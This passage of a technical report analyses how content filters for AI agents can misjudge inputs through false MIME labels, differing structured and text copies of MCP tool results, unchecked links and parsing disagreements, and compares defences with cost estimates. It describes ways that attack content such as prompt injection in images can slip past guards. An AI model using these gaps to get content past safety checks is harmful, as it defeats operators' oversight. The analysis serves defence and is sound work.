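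Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The AI application runs a client, and the tool's provider runs a server. Developers build clients and servers with code libraries called software development kits (SDKs). In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main SDKs.

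### What a tool sends back

Suppose an agent is preparing an expense claim and needs a taxi receipt from a company's travel system. The client sends the system's MCP server the name of a tool and some arguments, and the server returns a result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a result can contain several items, each of which is text, an image, audio, a link to a resource or an embedded resource. A resource is data that the server offers as context for the model, such as a file. The travel system might return a text item with the fare, an image item with the scanned receipt, and a link to the month's full statement.

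Image and audio data are sent as base64 text with a MIME type. The November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), requires a MIME type for every image but accepts any string as its value. The MIME type is optional for links. An embedded resource has one field for text and another for binary data, and the server determines which to fill.

The server can also add a structured copy of the result, with the data in named fields so that programs can use it easily. For the taxi receipt, the fields might be the date, the fare and the currency.

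### Who writes each label

A filter could route on any of these labels.

| Label | What it describes | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of item | Text, image, audio, link or embedded resource | The MCP server |
| MIME type | The format of the item's data | The MCP server |
| Text or binary field | How an embedded resource stores its contents | The MCP server |
| Name or address, including any file extension | The resource | The MCP server |
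| Output schema | The fields to expect in the structured copy | The MCP server, before the call |
| Content-Type of the reply | The outer message, not the items in it | The MCP server |
| Content-Type of a linked web file | The file behind the link | The web server that hosts it |
| Request headers | The operation and tool that the client asked for | The client |

The MCP server writes nearly all the type labels on the inputs that agents receive from tools, often for content it did not create. A tool that reads web pages passes on whatever strangers have published, and its operator may copy the page's own label or apply a default, so even an honest operator can attach a false label. A filter also cannot safely decide which servers to trust from the names they give themselves. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that nothing in the protocol verifies those names and advises developers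 not to base security decisions on them.

The labels also do not determine which items reach the model, because clients forward different items. *Structured Content vs Content* (2026), a survey of the source code of 18 open-source agent projects, found that Cline forwarded text and images to the model, while crewAI forwarded only the text of the first item. For the taxi receipt, C(x) would be {text, image} with Cline and {text} with crewAI. A company that runs one filter for both clients has to check the scan.

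### The Python SDK drops its syntax check

Until March 2026, the MCP SDK for Python checked the spelling of a MIME type against a pattern when a developer defined a resource, and rejected any label that did not match. The pattern was too narrow, so the SDK rejected some valid labels, such as a plain text label with the character set in quotation marks. An earlier patch had widened the pattern without fixing that case.

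The developer maxisbey deleted the test in *fix: remove MIME type validation from MCPServer Resource* (2026). maxisbey notes that the MCP specification defines the MIME type as an optional string with no restrictions, and that the TypeScript, Go and C# SDKs do not validate it. In the Python SDK, the test applied to individual resources but not to resource templates, which describe a family of resources. maxisbey calls the test the only MIME type validation "anywhere in the MCP ecosystem", but a comparison of four SDKs cannot support a claim that broad.

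The change removed very little protection. Let W be the set of well-formed labels and T(b) the set of labels that are true of the bytes b. The deleted test asked whether a label m belonged to W. A filter needs to know whether

m ∈ T(b)

and no test that ignores b can answer that. The label "image/png" is well formed whether the data beside it is a PNG, a PDF or a web page. The old test also made the opposite mistake when it refused true labels that it considered badly written. At best it caught typing errors, which might have spared a router some labels it could not interpret.

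The test also ran in the server SDK rather than in the client, so it did not protect clients from servers written with another SDK or by someone who wanted to mislead.

### A logo labelled as plain text

A bug in the same SDK shows how a non-malicious server can send a false label. In January 2025, *Resource Mime Type is ignored* (eiseleMichael, 2025) described a resource that returned the logo of the website Hacker News. The developer's code declared the type as image/png and returned the picture encoded as a string, but the SDK ignored the declaration and reported the resource to clients as text/plain.

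The bug came from a default in the SDK, which chose the label based on the kind of value the developer's code returned. It used text/plain for strings and application/octet-stream, a generic label for binary data, for raw bytes. A project maintainer confirmed the bug nine days after the report and wrote a fix that preserves the declared type. A syntax test would have accepted both "text/plain" and "image/png", since both are well formed.

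As with any encoded data that a filter checks as text, the result would have been input type confusion only if the client decoded the string and showed the model a picture. The bug report is only about the label and does not mention an agent or a filter.

A filter could have detected the error without examining the picture, because the SDK had put the data in the field for binary contents, which does not fit a plain-text label. Comparing the label with the field would not have helped with the generic label, which fits the binary field but gives the router no type to act on.

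### Two copies of the same result

A structured copy creates a different problem, because the filter and the model may read different copies. The specification recommends that a server sending a structured copy also send the same data as a text item for older clients, but it does not state which one a client should give to the model.

*Structured Content vs Content* sorted 19 clients by what they did with a result that contained both. (Microsoft's agent framework counts twice, because its Python and .NET versions behave differently.)

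| What the model receives | Clients |
|---|---|
| The ordinary items only | 10 |
| The structured copy in place of the text | 4 |
| Both | 4 |
| Both, or the structured copy alone if there are no ordinary items | 1 |

A filter that checks only the ordinary items would therefore miss the structured copy in nine of the 19 clients. Goose, one of the ten in the first row, gives the model the ordinary items in conversation but uses the structured copy, if there is one, when the model writes code to process a result.

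This matters only when a server sends both copies and they differ, and many servers send only one. The companion survey of servers, also called *Structured Content vs Content*, examined 22 and found three that sent both. Its compiler picked servers to illustrate different approaches, so the survey is a poor guide to how common the practice is. The copies can differ for good reasons. For example, Desktop Commander, one of the three, puts a summary in the text copy and file preview data in the structured copy.

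The structured and text copies of a tool's output can also differ by mistake. *MCP server*, a bug report about the command-line program of the code-hosting company GitLab, describes a structured copy that held only details of how the output was split into pages, while the text held the actual answer. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used the structured copy instead of the text, so users who asked for a list of proposed code changes got the page details. A filter that read the text would have approved a list that Claude Code did not use.

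In *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, Jim_Beno (August 2026) tested four clients with a server that put different random markers in the text and structured copies of a tool result. The model could repeat a marker only if it had received it. In the code editor Cursor, models repeated only the markers from the ordinary text. Claude Code and the desktop apps for Claude and ChatGPT preferred the structured copy. Jim_Beno also reports that in May, MCP's core maintainers deferred a proposal to clarify the matter.

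When the server sent only a structured copy, the model in Cursor received an empty result. Cursor's staff replied that this was unintended and that they were tracking it. Cursor lets developers run their own program after each tool call, but passes that program only the ordinary items, which are also all the model currently receives. If Cursor fixes the problem by forwarding the structured copy to the model when there is nothing else, a filter that runs as one of these programs would have nothing to check unless Cursor also changes what it passes to the program.

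These are mostly parsing disagreements and not input type confusion, since both copies are text.

### Links that the client opens later

When a tool returns a link to a file, a filter can't check the file's type until the client fetches it. For example, if a taxi tool returns a link to a monthly statement, the filter can check the link's address and description but not the statement itself. The link may include a MIME type, but the server supplies that label before the client has received the file.

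Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) allows a client to fetch a resource directly from the web if its address begins with https. The file then bypasses the MCP server and any gateway that inspects only MCP traffic. The web server that hosts the file supplies its own Content-Type, which may not match the label on the link. If the filter checks only the link, F(x) is {text}, while C(x) may include an image or a PDF. If the filter also downloads and checks the file, it faces the time-of-check problem, because the client may later receive a different version.

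The security rules for resources cover addresses, access permissions and the correct encoding of binary data. They include no check of a resource's declared type against its contents, whether the resource arrives through a link or inside a result.

### The comparison of headers and body

The July 2026 version does require a comparison of this kind for requests. Companies often put a gateway between clients and servers to direct traffic, limit its rate or block certain operations. Under earlier versions, a gateway had to parse the body of each request to identify which tool the client was requesting. Clients now copy that information into HTTP headers, which are short labelled lines before the body that ordinary network equipment can read. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) defines these headers.

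| Header | What the client copies into it | When the client must send it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Protocol-Version | The version of MCP in use | Every request |
| Mcp-Method | The operation, such as a tool call | Every request |
| Mcp-Name | The name of the tool or prompt, or the address of the resource | Tool calls, resource reads and prompt requests |
| Mcp-Param, followed by a name | An argument that the server has marked for copying | Tool calls that give the argument a value |

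Copying creates a risk that the values in the header and body differ. A gateway might approve a request because the header names a harmless tool, while the server runs a different tool named in the body. Any server that processes the body must therefore compare the two values and reject mismatches with an HTTP "400 Bad Request" status and the MCP error HeaderMismatch (code -32020). A missing required header or an invalid character causes the same error.

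The comparison allows for harmless differences in format. For instance, a server should treat 42 and 42.0 as equal, and it must decode any header value that the client encoded before comparing it. If a copied argument causes the error, the client should fetch the current list of tools and try again, since the server may have changed which arguments clients should copy.

The specification's stated reason is that security problems can arise when parts of a network rely on "different sources of truth". For example, according to SEP-2243, the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers, a malicious client could have a request routed to a less secure region while carrying out an operation meant for a high-security one, or give a false customer identifier to evade a rate limit.

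This is the interpretation conflict that MITRE describes. Under the rule, the server acts only when h = v, where h is the value in the header and v is the value that the server reads from the body. Whatever the gateway determined from h is then also true of the request that the server carries out. For the copied fields, the third of the five premises is false. The rule works because the consumer enforces it, whereas the nosniff header tells a browser to follow a label without testing it.

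### Gateways and older versions

A gateway gets this protection only if the server behind it makes the comparison, and servers built for earlier versions of the protocol do not. The specification therefore advises gateways that enforce a policy on the copied values to check the protocol version first, and to reject the request if the version header is missing or the version is too old to require the comparison.

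This is a recommendation, while the server's comparison is mandatory. A gateway that follows it rejects requests from every client that has not been updated. The four main SDKs supported the new version on the day of its release, but the companies that use them still have to upgrade their own programs. An operator who cannot wait for that could keep parsing the body of older requests, as gateways did before.

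Matching values can still be false, because a model or a malicious client may supply the copied arguments and put the same wrong customer identifier in both places. SEP-2243 therefore requires servers to check such an identifier against the user's permissions before granting access.

### Why the check does not reach tool results

The comparison covers only the client's request. When the travel system sends back the taxi receipt, the reply has its own Content-Type, which must be either application/json or text/event-stream. The client uses this label to determine whether to expect one message or a series of messages. The label does not depend on whether the result contains images or text. The scan's image/png label is inside the message, and no rule requires the client or a gateway to compare it with anything.

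Copying that label into a header would not solve the problem, because a program has to examine the bytes to catch the error. HeaderMismatch compares one declaration with another, and a server that mislabels a picture could send the same wrong label twice. The SDK bug would have put text/plain in both places.

The same applies to files that an agent sends to a tool. If an agent passes a document as an argument, the server can request that a short value, such as a region name, be copied into a header. The rule then guarantees that the region in the header matches the region in the body, but it does not check the document's type. The headers also exist only when MCP runs over HTTP. Many clients start a server as a program on the same computer and exchange messages with it directly, without headers.

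The specification sets general duties for results: servers must "sanitize tool outputs", and clients should "validate tool results before passing to LLM". It does not define what a client should validate, so a client that checks only that a result is a well-formed message could claim to comply. If the server has published an output schema, the client should also test the structured copy against it. This test can confirm that the fare is a number, but not that a text field is free of harmful instructions.

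Every result has a label showing whether it is complete or the tool needs more input from the user. Clients must treat any value of this label that they do not recognise as invalid. There is no equivalent rule for an image's MIME type, so each client can handle unfamiliar types differently.

### Stricter rules for icons

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification contains the missing rule, but for icons, the small pictures that a server can supply to display beside a tool's name. It gives detailed instructions for handling them.

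| Question | Icon | Image in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| How far should the client trust the MIME type? | It is advisory only | The specification gives no rule |
| Should the client examine the bytes? | Yes, by their opening signature | Only under the general advice to validate results |
| What if the label and bytes disagree? | Reject the icon | The specification gives no rule |
| Which formats are acceptable? | A strict list, with at least PNG and JPEG | Whatever the client and model support |

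Clients should fetch icons without sending login data and confirm that they come from the same origin as the server. An icon therefore gets closer scrutiny than a scanned document that the model will read and act on.

The difference is probably historical. Applications display icons in their interfaces, often using the same technology that draws web pages, and the specification warns that an SVG icon can contain code. Developers have known about that danger since the browser attacks of the 2000s. The danger does not arise when a model only looks at a picture, although words in the picture can still influence the model. Icons are also easier to restrict, because a client can accept only two formats and lose little, whereas tools are meant to return many kinds of data.

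A client could apply the icon rule to images in results. The rule would have caught the mislabelled logo, because the opening bytes of a PNG do not match a plain text label. It would also have blocked a harmless picture from an honest server until the SDK's developers fixed the bug. The rule is less useful for text formats, most of which have no opening signature, and it does not show whether an image checker will read the words on a correctly labelled receipt.

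In April 2026, IBM's ContextForge, a gateway for MCP traffic, adopted a code change, *feat(security): add MIME type restrictions for resources (US-2)* (msureshkumar88, 2026), that restricts the MIME types of resources and caps their size at 100 kilobytes. If the labels are accurate, this restriction keeps out types that the operator has no checker for.

### Security advisories

Two security advisories for MCP's Go SDK describe messages that could have passed a gateway's inspection even though the receiving program would interpret them differently. Both concern message field names, not file types.

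NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers versions of the SDK before 1.3.1. These versions used the Go language's standard parser, which ignores capitalization in field names, although MCP's message format requires exact names. A gateway that looked only for the exact name might have overlooked a field that the SDK accepted, and the entry lists bypassing such inspection as a possible effect. The SDK's developers replaced the parser in version 1.3.1.

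The replacement had a related fault. According to Docker Scout's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj*, it still treated some non-identical field names as equivalent, and if a message contained two such names, the later one could override the earlier. As before, a gateway might miss a field, and SDKs in different languages might read the same message differently. The repair for one parsing disagreement introduced another, which supports Jana and Shmatikov's argument about malware scanners that it is very hard to match another program's parser exactly.

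Both advisories describe what parsing disagreements could have caused. Such faults matter less in the copied fields for a gateway that relies on the new headers, because the server compares each header with the value it parsed from the body. They would still matter to a gateway that reads tool results, which are not checked this way.

People discovered the other cases in this section (the mislabelled logo, GitLab's page details and Cursor's empty results) as ordinary bugs because something visibly failed to work. A false label that let harmful content through might not cause a visible failure. Even a person who watches an agent closely can be misled about what it has received. Cursor's chat window showed the user the full structured data while the model received nothing, and it took a purpose-built server with random markers to establish this.

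## Defences and what each one costs

A defence against input type confusion needs to make only one of the five premises false. Most defences also block or damage some harmless inputs. This section compares these losses using a hypothetical service that receives one million harmless inputs a day. The error rates are assumptions, except where a named source measured them.

### Refusing inputs whose types disagree

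A filter can compare an input's declared type with the type it infers from the bytes and refuse the input if they differ. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, lists both types in its guidelines for network gateways, where the file extension gives the "purported" type and the file header gives the actual one. OWASP, a software security non-profit, advises developers in its *File Upload Cheat Sheet* not to rely on the declared type for security, but considers checking it a quick way to catch accidental uploads of the wrong kind of file. It also warns against relying only on the signature at the start of the file.

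The comparison weakens the second premise, because a sender can no longer steer the router with a false label. It doesn't help with correctly labelled inputs that can be read in several ways, such as the sales report PDF or a polyglot labelled as one of its two formats. A sender who can mislead the type classifier can also make the two types match.

Refusing mismatched inputs penalises people whose software applies the wrong label. If 1% of the hypothetical service's inputs are innocently mislabelled, the filter blocks 10,000 harmless inputs a day. The operator could reduce this by refusing only mismatches that would change which checkers run. A PNG labelled as a JPEG goes to the same image checker either way, and if 80% of the mismatches were of that kind, refusals would fall to 2,000 a day. The Australian guidelines call for holding suspicious files until someone has reviewed them, which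 is gentler than refusal, but at one minute each, 10,000 reviews would take about 167 hours of work every day.

### Making one type decision for every stage

The filter can determine the input's type once and attach it to the input, instead of leaving each program to work it out. Every later program, including the consumer, must then read the input as that type or refuse it. This makes the third premise false, because the consumer can no longer read the input in a way the filter did not check. It also makes mistakes safer. If the filter wrongly records a PDF as a picture, the consumer tries to open it as a picture and fails, so the user gets an error message and the model gets no unchecked pages.

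*Tug-of-War* proposes a looser version for ordinary computers. The operating system would record each file's type, and any program that identified the file as a different type would report the mismatch, so that the system could warn the user and the other programs. The programs would need to use the same names for file types. The default installations of three operating systems contained 1,261 different MIME types, 546 of which were missing from the official register. One program may call an archive application/zip and another application/x-zip, and a simple comparison would count that as a mismatch.

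For an AI filter, the decision has to cover modalities as well as format. Every stage may identify the sales report as a PDF while the page images still go unchecked. A record such as "PDF, text only" would close this gap if the consumer then ignored the images. The decision also has to stay attached to the same bytes, which a filter can ensure by storing a hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if the file does. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), part of the New Zealand signals intelligence agency's security manual, lists hash comparison among its integrity checks and recommends dropping or quarantining content that fails.

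Most of the cost is engineering, because the operator has to change every program that reads the input. A company that sends files to an outside provider's model usually can't make that change everywhere, because the provider's interface determines the file type separately.

### Re-encoding

Re-encoding means decoding an input and writing it out again in one known format, which drops whatever the decoder did not use. The new file should have only one reading, and its type is known because the filter wrote it. The image cleaner ImSan works this way, and it removed the second format from every polyglot in a small sample.

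Rewriting an image does not destroy all malicious content injected into it, although OWASP states that it does. Harmful words in a picture survive because they are part of the picture. Data stored in the pixels can also survive if the new format is lossless. In the Lazarus attack that Koch and colleagues describe, the attackers' own code converted a picture to another format as one step in unpacking the malware. The decoder is also a risk, because it processes untrusted bytes and may contain bugs that an attacker can exploit.

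The Australian and New Zealand agencies both recommend a stronger measure, converting files to a different type. New Zealand's GCSB recommends sanitisation, which removes risky parts but keeps the original format, only where conversion is unsuitable. The agencies' advice concerns malware and data leaks. When the files go to a multimodal model, the same conversions can also add or remove modalities.

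| Recommended conversion | Effect on what a model may read |
|---|---|
| PDF to plain text | Removes page images, including charts and handwriting |
| PowerPoint to images | Turns typed words into pictures of words, which the image checker must be able to read |
| Word to PDF | Can add page images that the model would not have received from the Word file |

The Word conversion could create a gap where none existed. For example, with OpenAI's interface and only a text checker, converting the file to make it safer would add "image" to C(x) but not to F(x).

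Re-encoding also takes computing time and can reduce image quality. It changes the file's bytes, which invalidates any digital signature on the file. Hospital images that are meant to open in two formats would open in only one after re-encoding.

### Checking what the consumer will receive

Several of these measures follow the principle that a filter should check the exact representation the consumer will receive. Checking the original upload gives limited assurance if another program later extracts its text, resizes its images or transcribes its audio.

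Let g be all the conversion that happens to an input x before the consumer reads it. The safest order is to compute

y = g(x)

once, check y, and pass the same y to the consumer. If the filter makes its own conversion f(x), safety depends on f(x) and g(x) having the same content. Jana and Shmatikov's work on malware scanners suggests that this is very hard to guarantee with two separate programs.

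In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that resizing an image can change what a model reads in it (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*). The company recommends that developers limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. If some conversion is unavoidable, it advises showing the user a preview of what the model will receive, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. It does not consider choosing the least vulnerable resizing algorithm a robust defence. A preview helps only when someone looks at it, so it offers little protection to an agent that reads thousands of receipts overnight.

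Checking y makes the third premise false and prevents parsing disagreements. It doesn't help if the checker reads only part of what it receives, as AWS's image filter does with its 100-word limit.

One drawback is lost detail. To give GuardReasoner-Omni and a higher-resolution model the same picture, an operator would have to shrink it to the guard's limit, and the model could then miss small print that it would otherwise have read. An operator using an outside provider also needs to know the size at which the provider starts to resize images, and keep uploads below it.

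### Running every checker that could apply

If every checker runs on every input, the router can't pick the wrong one, and the first premise is false. This takes too much computation to be practical for a malware scanner with hundreds of formats, so a detector such as PolyConv offers a compromise by listing the formats that need checking. An AI filter has only about four modalities to cover.

False alarms are the larger cost. Suppose the hypothetical service has four checkers, each of which wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, and blocks an input if any of them flags it. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless inputs blocked is

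1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴ ≈ 0.0394

or about 3.94%. The service would block about 39,400 harmless inputs a day, against 10,000 with one checker. Errors are rarely independent, and the total depends on how much they overlap.

| Overlap between the four checkers' false alarms | Harmless inputs blocked a day |
|---|---|
| All four flag the same inputs | 10,000 |
| Half of each checker's false alarms fall on inputs that all four flag, and the rest are independent | About 24,850 |
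| Independent errors | About 39,400 |
| No input gets more than one false alarm | 40,000 |

Guards with the same base model and similar training data, such as OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni, probably raise many of the same false alarms. A text checker and an audio checker that judge different parts of a message are less likely to. This overlap lowers the total number of false alarms, but checkers that share false alarms may also miss the same harmful inputs, in which case running all of them adds little protection.

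Blocking only when two checkers flag an input would cut false alarms to about 590 a day if their errors were independent. It would also undo the defence, because a harmful picture that only the image checker can read would get just one flag and pass.

A 1% error rate is optimistic for some inputs. Wang and colleagues tested harmless combinations of text and other media whose wording resembles attacks, and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 37% of them and MiMo-V2.5 15%. These were deliberately hard cases, and ordinary traffic would contain few of them. Senders can also cause false alarms on purpose. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tests a method for doing this on four guards that read text and images. A service that blocks an input when any one checker flags it is more exposed to this, since the sender only has to mislead one checker.

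### Using one guard for all modalities

A unified guard makes the first premise false without multiplying false alarms. At the same 1% error rate, it would block 10,000 harmless inputs a day instead of 39,400. But the operator loses the accuracy of the best specialised checkers. Zhu and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-Omni with many of these checkers.

| Test | GuardReasoner-Omni | Specialised guard |
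|---|---|---|
| Text requests, average F1 | 82.0% | 84.3% (Qwen3Guard) |
| UCF-Crime videos, accuracy | 89.7% | 96.4% (SafeWatch) |
| XD-Violence videos, accuracy | 94.9% | 93.8% (SafeWatch) |
| FVC videos, accuracy | 57.4% | 79.8% (SafeWatch) |

These video scores are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that the same guard caught only 8% of harmful videos sent alone. Familiarity with the test datasets may explain part of the difference. GuardReasoner-Omni's listed training data included samples from UCF-Crime and XD-Violence but none from FVC, on which it did much worse. Its audio results also vary widely, from an F1 score of 45% on one set of recordings to 100% on another. Operators should therefore test a unified guard on the kinds of input their service receives, one modality at a time, before removing the specialised checkers.

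### Comparing what the model predicts from each modality

FlowGuard checks the consumer's predictions for signs of trouble. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, 2026) designed it for cases like the rooftop example, where the text and picture each seem harmless alone.

FlowGuard runs the model three times on a message: with the text alone, with the image and a neutral request to describe it, and with both together. Each run gives a probability for every token that could begin the answer. Call these three distributions Pₜ, Pᵥ and Pₘ. FlowGuard then calculates four numbers:

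Uᵥ = D(Pₘ ‖ Pₜ)

Uₜ = D(Pₘ ‖ Pᵥ)

R = 1 − J(Pₜ, Pᵥ)

S = [H(Pₜ) + H(Pᵥ)] / 2 − H(Pₘ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the second distribution approximates the first poorly. Uᵥ measures how far the image moves the prediction from the text-only prediction, and Uₜ does the same for the text. J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure between 0 and 1, so R is high when text and image lead to similar answers. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and S is positive when the model is more certain with both inputs than it was on average with either alone. For a photograph of a cat and the question "What is this?", S is positive. In many of the attacks S was negative, because combining the inputs left the model less certain.

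An isolation forest learned the normal range of the four numbers from 10,000 ordinary questions about pictures and needed no examples of attacks. The algorithm treats a point as unusual if a few random splits are enough to separate it from the rest. A classifier that Yeon and colleagues trained on known attacks recognised those attacks better than the isolation forest did, but it performed much worse on other test sets.

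On LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, FlowGuard reduced the success rate of attacks that combined text and images from 84–96% to 8–9%, and that of text-only attacks from 48–58% to 9–14%. Llama Guard 4, an ordinary multimodal guard, did better than FlowGuard on text-only attacks in two of the test sets, and Yeon and colleagues recommend adding a defence designed for text.

The next table shows how the results changed when the team varied the share of training examples that FlowGuard was set to treat as abnormal. The last column applies each false alarm rate to the hypothetical service.

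| Share treated as abnormal | Successful attacks | False alarms | Harmless inputs blocked a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 11.4% | 1.3% | 13,000 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 5.2% | 52,000 |
| 10% | 7.8% | 9.8% | 98,000 |
| Automatic | 8.2% | 2.4% | 24,000 |

The automatic setting, which the team used for its main results, looks better than it should. It raised fewer false alarms than the 5% setting and also let fewer attacks through. If the settings differ only in where they place the cut-off on one score, a setting with fewer false alarms should let more attacks through. Until someone repeats the test, the other rows are a safer guide to the trade-off.

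FlowGuard took about 1.3 seconds per input, compared with 2.3 seconds for Llama Guard 4. At that speed, processing one million inputs a day would require about 15 machines like the team's running continuously. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces restrict. With the partial list of probabilities available for GPT-4.1 mini, attacks still succeeded 10.4% of the time on average. FlowGuard covers one image with text, and the team leaves multiple images and longer conversations to future work.

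For those inputs, FlowGuard makes the third premise largely false because it examines the reading that the consumer uses. But it detects unusual combinations rather than harm itself. Yeon and colleagues warn that it may disproportionately flag rare but legitimate inputs. They recommend using varied reference examples and regularly checking the false alarms.

### Rejecting types the filter can't check

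Official guidance is clearest about inputs that a filter cannot inspect. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidelines require gateways to block them, and GCSB recommends blocking them and alerting someone. Both agencies also recommend a list of allowed file types, which GCSB makes mandatory for classified systems. OWASP advises developers to accept only the file extensions the business needs, and considers a list of forbidden extensions dangerous because it lets through any extension someone forgot to list.

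Under such a rule, the consumer never receives an input that no checker can read, so the third premise is false and coverage gaps close. Applying the rule to containers takes care. Both agencies recommend unpacking archives and checking each file inside, while limiting memory and processing so that a badly built archive cannot disable the filter. They also recommend decrypting encrypted files for inspection.

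A multimodal model needs more than a list of allowed formats. Both agencies give the example of an email filter that allows only Microsoft Office documents and PDFs, but these formats can carry text and images together. An AI service needs a list that pairs each format with a type of content, such as "PDF with text" and "PDF with page images", and should accept a pair only if it has a checker for it.

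The number of harmless inputs blocked depends on how often the type detector fails to identify a file. Inside Google, Magika couldn't identify 3% of files. At that rate, the hypothetical service would block 30,000 harmless inputs a day, though people probably send a chat assistant more common formats than Google's systems receive. GCSB recommends a process for releasing blocked files that someone has a valid reason to send.

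### Limiting what an agent may do

The remaining approach is to assume that some unchecked content will reach the model and to restrict what can happen next, which makes the fifth premise false. David C argues for this approach in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Database software can strictly separate instructions from data, but a language model only predicts the next token from its whole input. David C therefore thinks it very possible that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection, and recommends limits enforced by ordinary software outside the model.

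One rule he endorses is that when a model reads material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If A is the set of actions open to the agent, and B₁ to Bₙ are the sets open to the people whose material it has read, the agent may then take only the actions in

A ∩ B₁ ∩ … ∩ Bₙ

The rule works even when every type label is wrong, because it depends on who supplied the input, not on its type.

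Applied strictly, it can also stop the agent from doing its job. The agent with the taxi receipt has permission to submit expense claims, but the taxi company does not, so the agent could not submit the claim after reading the receipt. The operator could ask a person to approve each claim. Or one agent without privileges could read the receipt and pass only the date, fare and currency to another agent that submits claims. A field that accepts only a number cannot carry a hidden instruction, although the number may still be false.

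On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, released joint guidance on AI agents with similar recommendations. The agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions, checks wherever information enters or leaves the system, and validation of tool responses. They say a person should approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Trail of Bits likewise recommends requiring the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call.

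Written safety instructions are a weaker defence. Zhang and colleagues tested one such defence, SAGE, delivered as a message from the operator. It protected Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 against encoded requests placed in images, but largely failed to protect GPT-4o mini and a smaller Gemini model.

Approvals take people's time, and someone who approves hundreds of routine claims may stop reading them. Limits on actions also don't prevent harm that needs no action, such as a chat assistant describing an abusive picture to a child.

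### How the defences compare

| Defence | Premise it makes false | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse mismatched types | Second, for false labels | Correctly labelled inputs with several readings | Blocks innocently mislabelled inputs |
| One type decision | Third | Parsing disagreements | Changes to every program |
| Re-encoding | Second | Harmful content in the picture or text itself | Lost data and broken signatures |
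| Check what the consumer receives | Third | Checkers' own errors | Close coordination and less detail |
| Run every checker | First | Risks that arise from combinations | False alarms and computing |
| One guard for all modalities | First | Modalities the guard judges poorly | Lower accuracy than some specialised guards |
| FlowGuard | Third, for text with an image | Audio, video and long conversations | Three model runs and false alarms |
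| Reject types without a checker | Third | Checkers' own errors | Blocks unusual legitimate files |
| Limit an agent's actions | Fifth | Harm that needs no action | Approvals and a less capable agent |

A company that runs both the filter and the model gets the most protection with the fewest false alarms by converting each input once and checking the result. A company that depends on an outside model has less control over conversion, but even without the provider's help it can reject inputs it cannot check and limit what its agents do.

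### Auditing agreement with ordinary files

An operator can find many mismatches by auditing the system with harmless files of the kinds that users send, including scanned pages, PDFs with charts, and videos with speech. For each file, the operator records the declared type, the type the filter inferred, which checkers ran, what each checker received, and what the consumer received.

The simplest result is the share of files for which any two stages recorded different types. The operator should first treat equivalent labels, such as the two names for a ZIP archive, as the same, and then separate the disagreements that changed which checkers ran from those that did not. If 30 of 1,000 files produce a disagreement and 12 of those went to the wrong checker, those 12 need attention first.

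Agreement on the format does not prove coverage, so the operator also has to confirm that each modality the consumer received reached a checker able to read it. For one file, the covered share is

|F(x) ∩ C(x)| / |C(x)|

which is 1/2 for the sales report. A checker's technical specification may overstate what it reads, so a direct test is better. If the checker accepts a written policy, the operator can temporarily add a harmless word to the list of things to flag, then place that word in typed text, in a picture and in a recording. A checker that flags only the typed word has not shown that it can read the others.

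A small collection of files can miss rare disagreements. If 300 randomly chosen files produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 files, that limit falls to about 0.1%, or up to 1,000 inputs a day for the hypothetical service. An audit with ordinary files is also weak evidence of how the filter handles files built to deceive it, and it doesn't measure how well each checker judges harm. To measure that, the operator needs separate tests that count the guard's blocks apart from the model's refusals.

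The same records are useful in daily operation. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including a model's full input and output and its tool calls, because attackers often need several attempts and failed calls may reveal the early ones. Under the joint guidance, agents should have no write access to logs. Full logs can contain sensitive material, but an agreement audit requires only the types and the names of the checkers.

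GCSB requires agencies to audit the logs of data imported into classified systems at least monthly. An AI service should also repeat its audit whenever it changes a model, a setting or a software library. Results can also go out of date when a provider updates its model. In early 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that encoded requests in images were less likely to produce harmful answers than the same requests in text. When they collected the data again in August, the difference had disappeared.
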